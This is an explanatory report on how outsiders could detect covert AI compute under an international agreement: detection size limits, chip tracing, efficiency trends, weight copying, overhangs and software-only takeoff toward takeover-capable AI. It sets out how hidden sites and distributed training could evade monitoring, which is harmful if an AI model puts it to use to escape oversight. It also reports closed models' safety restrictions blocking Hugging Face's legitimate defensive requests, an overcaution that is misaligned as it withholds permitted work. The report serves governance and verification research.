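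Permits can reveal a project's plans before anything appears in an image. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may contain blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But publication rules vary by place, and plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of a Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 1,000 MW would usually have between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Larger errors happen when Epoch's researchers misidentify equipment. They once calculated that a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1,500 MW because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Their model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, where the cooling is hard to see from above.

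Independent images are still useful because companies' own accounts can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images for a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and for SpaceXAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that the announced progress did not always match what was on the ground.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (90% range 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. A small team working mostly from public sources tripled its coverage in about a year, even as the total grew. Much of the remaining compute is probably in sites that nobody is hiding, since the project prioritises the largest data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The team also has trouble finding sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

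### Where detection fails

A site of 100 MW is still very large. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the kind of chip that most AI runs on), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well outsiders could find much smaller sites. They wanted to know at what size an international agreement on AI would become impossible to enforce. The table gives their results for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The costs are based on Epoch AI's rate for large data centres, so they are only rough for small ones.

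| H100-equivalents | Power | Rough cost | Cooling equipment | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.8 billion | Very large outdoor arrays | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $380 million | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $38 million | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $4 million | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Hardly ever |

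A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has an unusual amount of cooling for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an analyst who saw a row of towers beside such a small building would have good reason to look more closely.

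A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would not have cooling towers, because they are not economical below about 5 to 10 MW. It would use chillers instead, like those used by supermarkets, hotels, hospitals and offices. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Better cameras would not help much in telling these sites from ordinary buildings, because the cooling equipment is the same.

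The 10 MW figure depends heavily on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published the Data Center Classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in his sample of known data centres and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university's computer cluster.

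Four sites are too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected. A classifier that found half of all such sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single open study. The study shows that 10 MW sites can be detected, but more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller ones.

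The test also used known data centres, whereas a search of a whole country would have to deal with false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that the world has only about 335 to 1,325 data centres of any kind above 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount.

Electricity records offer a second way to search. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. A power company can easily see a constant load of 10 MW, but aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have such loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW site is even harder to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses in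 the United States alone each have a similar load.

Power records are most useful when combined with images. The records can reveal that an ordinary-looking building uses a suspicious amount of electricity, and images can show that a heavy user is only a paper mill. But an outsider can't obtain the records without the power company's help, which a hostile state would not allow.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. They therefore conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

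The smallest site that images can reveal depends on power and cooling, so the amount of compute that fits below that limit will grow as chips improve. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 10 MW site has 10,000. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site already has about 1,400 per megawatt, so 10 MW of the same hardware would provide about 14,000.

### Chips without a known owner

Another approach is to count the chips manufacturers have made and find out who has them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

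Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could probably trace much of that remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

A million H100-equivalents is a very loose limit on the size of a single hidden site. That many in one place would need about a gigawatt, which would make the site one of the largest data centres in the world. Its power use and cooling would reveal it long before its owner ran out of untraced chips. The figure is more useful as a limit on the total across all hidden sites, but it is weak even there because knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal where the chip is or what it is being used for.

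The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI's later estimate was somewhat higher, although the two ranges overlap. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that large numbers of chips can change hands without a public record, even under export controls.

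Most of the offers CNAS found were small. Where sellers gave a quantity, offers averaged around 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. A site holding one such lot would be about the size at which satellite detection stops working. Assembling 100,000 chips this way would take scores of purchases, each of which might leave a trace.

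### An estimate for a covert project in China

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, and each must place its chips in data centres that the other can inspect. *Plan A* estimates how much compute a state could keep in a *covert project*, one that it hides from other states or inspectors.

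The group estimated with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the missing share is so small because most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace most of the others through the sales records of a few manufacturers. The essay puts the missing share at 1.5% of existing chips.

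Even a small diverted share can be a lot of hardware. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would hold roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the total, the world has about 34 million, and the diverted share would be between about 34,000 and 480,000. The upper figure is more than the largest data centre in the world had in mid-2025.

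The absolute number would be larger by the late 2020s, when the scenario places the agreement. The group's median estimate for the covert project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

A small share of the world's compute can also be a large share of one country's. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's. Monitors enforcing an agreement could then account for nearly all the chips in the world and still miss about one in seven of those in the country of most concern.

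The phrase "unambiguous evidence" is also broad. A covert data centre might attract attention without providing proof, as the Syrian reactor building did at first. The estimate does not address the political question of whether governments would act on suspicion.

Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They remain substantially uncertain and think more research could improve the estimate considerably. The group calculates that a project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That conclusion is even less certain than the estimated number of chips, because it also depends on how quickly better software reduces the hardware requirement.

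The estimate makes more sense as a judgement about what a well-run agreement could achieve than as a measure of what China could hide today. Without an agreement, nobody has to declare any chips, so China would not need to hide them from inspectors.

### What a visible site leaves unknown

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) thought that satellite images probably could not distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and warned that analysts might confuse either kind with other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help show whether a data centre is running, because chips that work and need cooling all day may keep the building's temperature within a narrow range.

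Power is also a poor guide to compute when the type of chip is uncertain. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were in a Huawei data centre at Wuhu, China, and cut its estimate of the site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which records both changes, also lists Lake Mariner with 210 MW and 293,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times Wuhu's revised compute for almost the same power. The Wuhu revision supports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's 2024 argument that the number and type of chips are difficult to work out from satellite images.

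Satellite images also don't show who is using a data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all the compute at Colossus 1, an older data centre in Memphis that SpaceXAI still owns, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, and several customers may share one site.

Companies can use the same chips to train a new model, test an idea or answer customers' questions, and a large site may do all three at once. An outsider who sees that a data centre is busy can't tell from that whether it is being used to train a more powerful model. Inspectors had a similar difficulty at Al Hakam in Iraq, except that most of the work in an AI data centre really is commercial.

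An AI model's capability is even harder to judge from outside. Analysts can estimate a state's nuclear breakout time from its centrifuges and uranium, but the number of chips in a data centre gives only a rough idea of what a model trained there will be able to do, because that also depends on the data, the methods and the length of training.

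## How fast the hardware needed for a given AI capability falls

The hardware a developer needs to train a model with a given capability falls every year as methods, data and chips improve. The largest sites still keep growing, because leading companies use these efficiency gains to build more capable models. A visible build-up of hardware may therefore give warning of the first project to reach a dangerous capability, but not of one that reaches it three years later.

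Aaron Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after the first project reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the best capability that anyone can reach. Catch-up may be faster, because latecomers already know that the goal is possible and can often find out how the leader reached it. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress properly would require knowing what an old method could have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

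### Why the requirement falls

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. For example, if a new way of filtering web pages lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

Latecomers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Distillation therefore helps latecomers much more than the first project, which has no stronger model to learn from.

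Better chips reduce the number of chips, the floor area and the electricity a project needs, but not the number of H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. At some tasks, newer chips' performance has improved faster than their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

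Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. This does not reduce the total compute, but ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each are much harder to find than one site with 10,000. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, and long-distance links carry far less data than the cables inside a building, so the method depends on exchanging results less often.

Barnett (2026) warned in *The Closing Window* that such techniques could eventually let a project train a dangerous model across clusters each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise that traffic.

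### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The usual starting point is the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a known formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of training data, and added terms that make both size and data count for more each year. They then calculated how fast those terms had to grow to match the models' actual results.

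The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any one date, which is false. Anson Ho now accepts that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. With newer data, the 95% interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests, or benchmarks, to put all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

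capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as methods and data improve. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on k. The three families separately gave factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

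Scher included distilled models, which those researchers had left out, because he wanted to measure catch-up. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a common index and tracked the least compute that had reached each score. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold by a weighted average. Individual results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can distort them.

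One reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the high figures. When Scher recalculated without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, the reader withdrew the objection. The reader still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and partly because newer "reasoning" models use more compute when they answer, which training figures omit. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

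The newest direct experiment gives a much lower figure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, compares small models trained on different combinations of public model recipes and data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The comparison uses scores on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data cut the compute requirement 12-fold over the period, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

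| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least compute for each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |
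| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Experiments on small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The last range is narrow because it covers only the noise in that experiment. The experiment also excluded distillation and the later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains. The catch-up rate is the most relevant for warning because it includes every method a latecomer could use, but it is also among the least certain. A rate between threefold and 20-fold a year seems a reasonable working assumption.

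### Gains that appear only at large scale

Anson Ho points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs are not different enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, and some from methods that help large training runs more than small ones.

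The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main improvements of that period. They found a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, or about 76-fold after allowing for improvements they could not test.

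Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as training runs got larger. If the trend holds up to the size typical of notable models in 2023, which is well below that year's largest runs, the change of design gives a 352-fold gain. All the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is a bold extrapolation, because runs of that size are about 100,000 times larger than any LSTM run in the experiments.

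If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with little compute have gained much less from better methods than the 22,000-fold figure suggests. But their small models were far smaller than anything a covert project would train. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at a fifth of its theoretical speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than 250 times as many as the 2023 runs to which they extended their trend. Such a site could therefore already use most of the gains they describe.

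Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. This matters more for how fast new methods appear than for how fast they spread. A small project would have trouble discovering the next transformer, but it could adopt it once a large company had tested and published it.

### An illustrative calculation

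Suppose a capability first takes 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the requirement then falls by a factor of r each year. The time until N H100-equivalents are enough is

years = log(100,000 / N) / log(r)

The figures below are illustrative, because nobody knows the starting requirement for a dangerous capability or whether any of these rates will last.

| Yearly fall | 10,000 are enough after | 1,000 are enough after | 100 are enough after |
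|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |

Outsiders can usually find an unhidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents but often miss one with 1,000. If the hardware needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, they have between two and four years before the capability fits into a site they would probably miss, or between one and two years if it falls by a factor of ten.

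Better chips shorten these times when the limit is electricity. If compute per megawatt keeps growing by about 40% a year, as it has at record sites, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed becomes a 4.2-fold yearly fall in the power needed. A capability that first needed 100 megawatts would need 10 megawatts after 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

The table assumes that every training run takes the same time. A project could instead use fewer chips for longer, since 1,000 chips can do in 30 months what 10,000 do in three. But if the hardware needed falls tenfold a year, a project with 1,000 chips would finish sooner by waiting a year for better methods and then training for three months. A state in that position has little reason to begin a conspicuous build-up early unless it wants to be first.

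As the hardware requirement falls, any *compute threshold*, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, also becomes less effective. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more sites and owners under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Inspectors could still watch declared sites and track new chips from the few factories that make them, but the number of buildings that might hold a forbidden cluster would keep growing. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make developers forget a better method.

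### DeepSeek's small training run

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to show that a small amount of hardware could produce a frontier model. Its R1 model came four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) describes R1 as matching o1 for a reported training cost of under $6 million. After R1's release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day.

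The $6 million figure covers much less than the whole project. DeepSeek published the figure for V3, the model it used to develop R1. The company multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and left out earlier research and experiments. The final run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, an export version of the H100 with slower connections, for about two months. Building a site of that size would cost about $78 million at Epoch AI's standard rate. Outside analysts estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, though some were much weaker than an H100.

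How close DeepSeek V3 was to the frontier depends on the test. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives V3 a combined score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 only matched a model that was 9.8 months old.

DeepSeek's final run would have needed about two megawatts, less than satellites can reliably pick out. This supports the claim that a latecomer can train a strong model at a site outsiders might miss. It does not show that a company with only 2,048 chips could have done the preceding research, or that anyone could have reached the capability first with so few chips. Anson Ho finds the speed of DeepSeek's catch-up unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if the company used a lot of distillation.

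### Copied weights

A latecomer can avoid training by copying a finished model. A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the largest published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner of a dangerous model can delete it but may be unable to prove to other states that no copies remain.

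A few chips can still be expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes two recommended setups for it, one with at least 64 chips and another with at least eight of Nvidia's newest. Most people who download the weights can't run them, but a company or a state easily could, and 64 chips would fit into a shipping container. Such a small site could run only a limited number of copies at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of agents working together.

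A large developer can use more compute in training to reduce the hardware needed to run a model, including for anyone who copies its weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed for each use by a factor of ten. Companies with many customers have good reason to make their models more efficient this way.

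Companies that publish their models' weights are now only a few months behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long before each major open model's release a closed model had first matched or beaten its score. The gap was mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. The lag then grows until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score.

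Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The true gap may be wider, because developers can tune a model to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

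Companies can also delay or stop publishing their models' weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. In July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission. Theft could shorten the lag to almost nothing, even if the developer chose not to publish.

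### Whether defenders stay ahead

One counterargument is that the most advanced systems also keep improving, so by the time a small group can afford a given capability, large companies and governments may have much stronger systems to use for defence. A few months' lead matters a lot when models improve quickly, and the real lead may be longer because companies can keep their best models unreleased. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable.

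This works only if defenders can use their advantage in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could exploit the delay. The attacks worked against six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders may also be unable to use the stronger systems. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safety restrictions blocked its requests. The company used an open GLM model instead, according to @IT.

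The reply is weaker still for harms that better AI cannot readily prevent. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, its instructions are just as dangerous when a much better model exists elsewhere. The better model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Copied models that can do AI research pose a different problem, since their owners might use them to catch up with the better models.

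An international agreement could also remove the defenders' lead by capping the hardware used for training. If governments stopped all training above 100,000 H100-equivalents while efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a hidden site with 10,000 would match the best permitted model after 2.1 years. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

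## Unused hardware and sudden gains from better software

Over several years, ordinary efficiency gains reduce the amount of hardware a project needs. One large advance in software could do the same almost at once if the machines needed to run it already exist. In such a hardware overhang, companies have bought and installed the equipment openly for other purposes, so outsiders who see the build-up learn nothing about the dangerous use that follows.

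### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) worked out how an overhang could arise. They examined a forecast by several prominent AI researchers, who expected computers more powerful than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades. These researchers thought the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, before 2060.

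The step from hardware to software is doubtful because people can build a fast computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. Sandberg (*Why early singularities are softer*, 2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He and Shulman therefore considered two cases.

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. That AI uses nearly all the computing power they can buy, which leaves little for running more copies, and further growth has to wait for more machines.

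If software is the bottleneck, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers look for a missing insight. When they find it, their existing machines can run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version. An intelligence explosion could then begin at once.

The table compares the two cases. It assumes that hardware doubles every two years and that a leading project can run exactly one copy when hardware first becomes sufficient. In the right-hand column, the insight comes ten doublings later.

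| Years after the breakthrough | Copies if hardware was the bottleneck | Copies if software was the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1,024 | About 1 million |

In the first case, other people have twenty years to get used to the new AI before a project can run 1,024 copies, while in the second they have no time. Ten doublings also take much less time now, just under six years at the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for the largest AI sites.

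A late breakthrough is also harder to foresee. When hardware is the bottleneck, forecasters can compare the falling price of computing with an estimate of what the AI needs, and watch companies build the machines. They can't track progress toward an insight this way. Sandberg expected a long run of disappointing results before the breakthrough, which would give governments little reason to maintain costly precautions. He concluded that an early intelligence explosion would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual.

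Counting copies overstates the jump in one respect. Sandberg thought insights came slowly partly because research is hard to divide up, so 10,000 people working for a year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten years. The same should be true of 1,024 copies of an AI, though their owner could instead run fewer copies faster on the same hardware.

In another respect the jump would be larger than the argument implies, because training a modern AI model takes far more hardware than running it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, has enough chips for more than 1,500 of the 64-chip setups recommended for running Kimi K3. Even a developer with no spare hardware could therefore run many copies as soon as training ended, which would make an early arrival less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected.

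### Whether an overhang exists now

There was a large overhang before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and a shortage has replaced the overhang.

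Chips that are already in use can also be part of an overhang. A company can switch machines from answering customers' questions to running research agents by the next day. If it normally used a quarter of its chips for research, switching the rest would quadruple its research capacity without buying or building anything, and its data centres would look as busy as before from outside. It would lose revenue, so it would probably do this only if it expected a very large gain.

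The number of agents those machines can run is also growing, by an estimated 4.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would double ten times in about four and a half years.

Switching chip factories to AI chips would take longer than using idle hardware. The AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen have considered whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. They estimated that AI accounted for around 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, when they wrote. Switching the rest from phone chips and other products would have allowed fewer than three more doublings of AI chip production.

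A present-day overhang therefore looks more like two or three doublings than ten. That is still enough to matter if a developer is close to a dangerous capability, and it could grow quickly if something slowed software progress while companies kept installing chips.

### A pause that lets chips accumulate

An agreement to slow AI down could set up sudden gains if it pauses software progress while hardware accumulates. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause software progress around 2030 but continue to add chips. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material piled up inside a city while a fire is held at the gates.

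Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times faster (5 × 5) than without the extra chips, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures are only illustrative because they extend a rough estimate over four tenfold increases.

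Banned algorithms would accumulate too. Under the agreement, companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned ones at once.

*Plan A*'s answer is for each side to put its data centres where the other could destroy them if it detected a violation, as thezvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy most of its rival's computers, and so lose its own, especially if it needed several days to detect the violation and decide what to do.

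Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Its main drawback is that AI developed with more compute is probably easier to supervise than AI developed with cleverer methods. Software also leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do. But a government that limits chips can add more later, whereas it would find it very hard to give up chips it had already accumulated. Davidson isn't sure which policy is safer, and he remains sympathetic to *Plan A* overall.

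### Software-only takeoff

In a *software-only takeoff*, AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do better research, so progress speeds up while the hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains that the gains could come from model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. The pace would not depend on how quickly chips could be made.

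Whether progress would speed up depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much AI research, whether by running twice as many copies or by running better ones.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software then doubles the research workforce. But the easiest ideas go first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce gives the change in the time needed:

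time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the extra work and the extra workforce cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months and r stays constant.

| r | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |
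| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |

Small differences in r have large effects, and nobody knows r to within a factor of two. Davidson started from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. He raised this to about 4, mainly because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. He then lowered it to about 3 because researchers in a software-only takeoff would no longer get more compute for experiments each year, and made further cuts for other effects of fixed hardware. His final median was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and the range includes both rapid acceleration and progress that soon slows.

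The acceleration would eventually hit limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for efficiency to grow by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before then, equivalent to six to sixteen years of progress at the recent rate. Forethought's researchers ran the model many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from the range they had assumed. The results follow from those assumptions and are not independent evidence for them.

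Greenblatt estimated r from the recent history of language models. He estimated that software improved 3 to 4 times a year, while compute grew about fourfold and the labour force about twofold. He reduced the labour figure to 1.6-fold because people working in parallel get in each other's way. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 in research and labour 0.6.

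His first calculation favoured acceleration, but he withdrew it after a reader found a mistake. The corrected formula, with a software gain of 3.5, is

r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The numerator contains the 0.6 because only labour grows in a software-only takeoff. If software efficiency grew fourfold a year, r would be almost exactly 1. It would be 0.3 at 1.57-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the previous section, and 1.7 at tenfold. All these figures double if each doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour, as Davidson's adjustment implies. Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only takeoff is feasible at roughly 50%, which seems reasonable given how much r depends on these assumptions.

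A dangerous system might emerge without a runaway process. A single large algorithmic advance could be enough, as could a one-time acceleration when AI takes over much of the research. Greenblatt and Mallen therefore gave a higher probability, about 75%, that takeover-capable AI is feasible without a massive expansion of chip production, assuming AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. They thought it about 60% likely to happen that way in practice.

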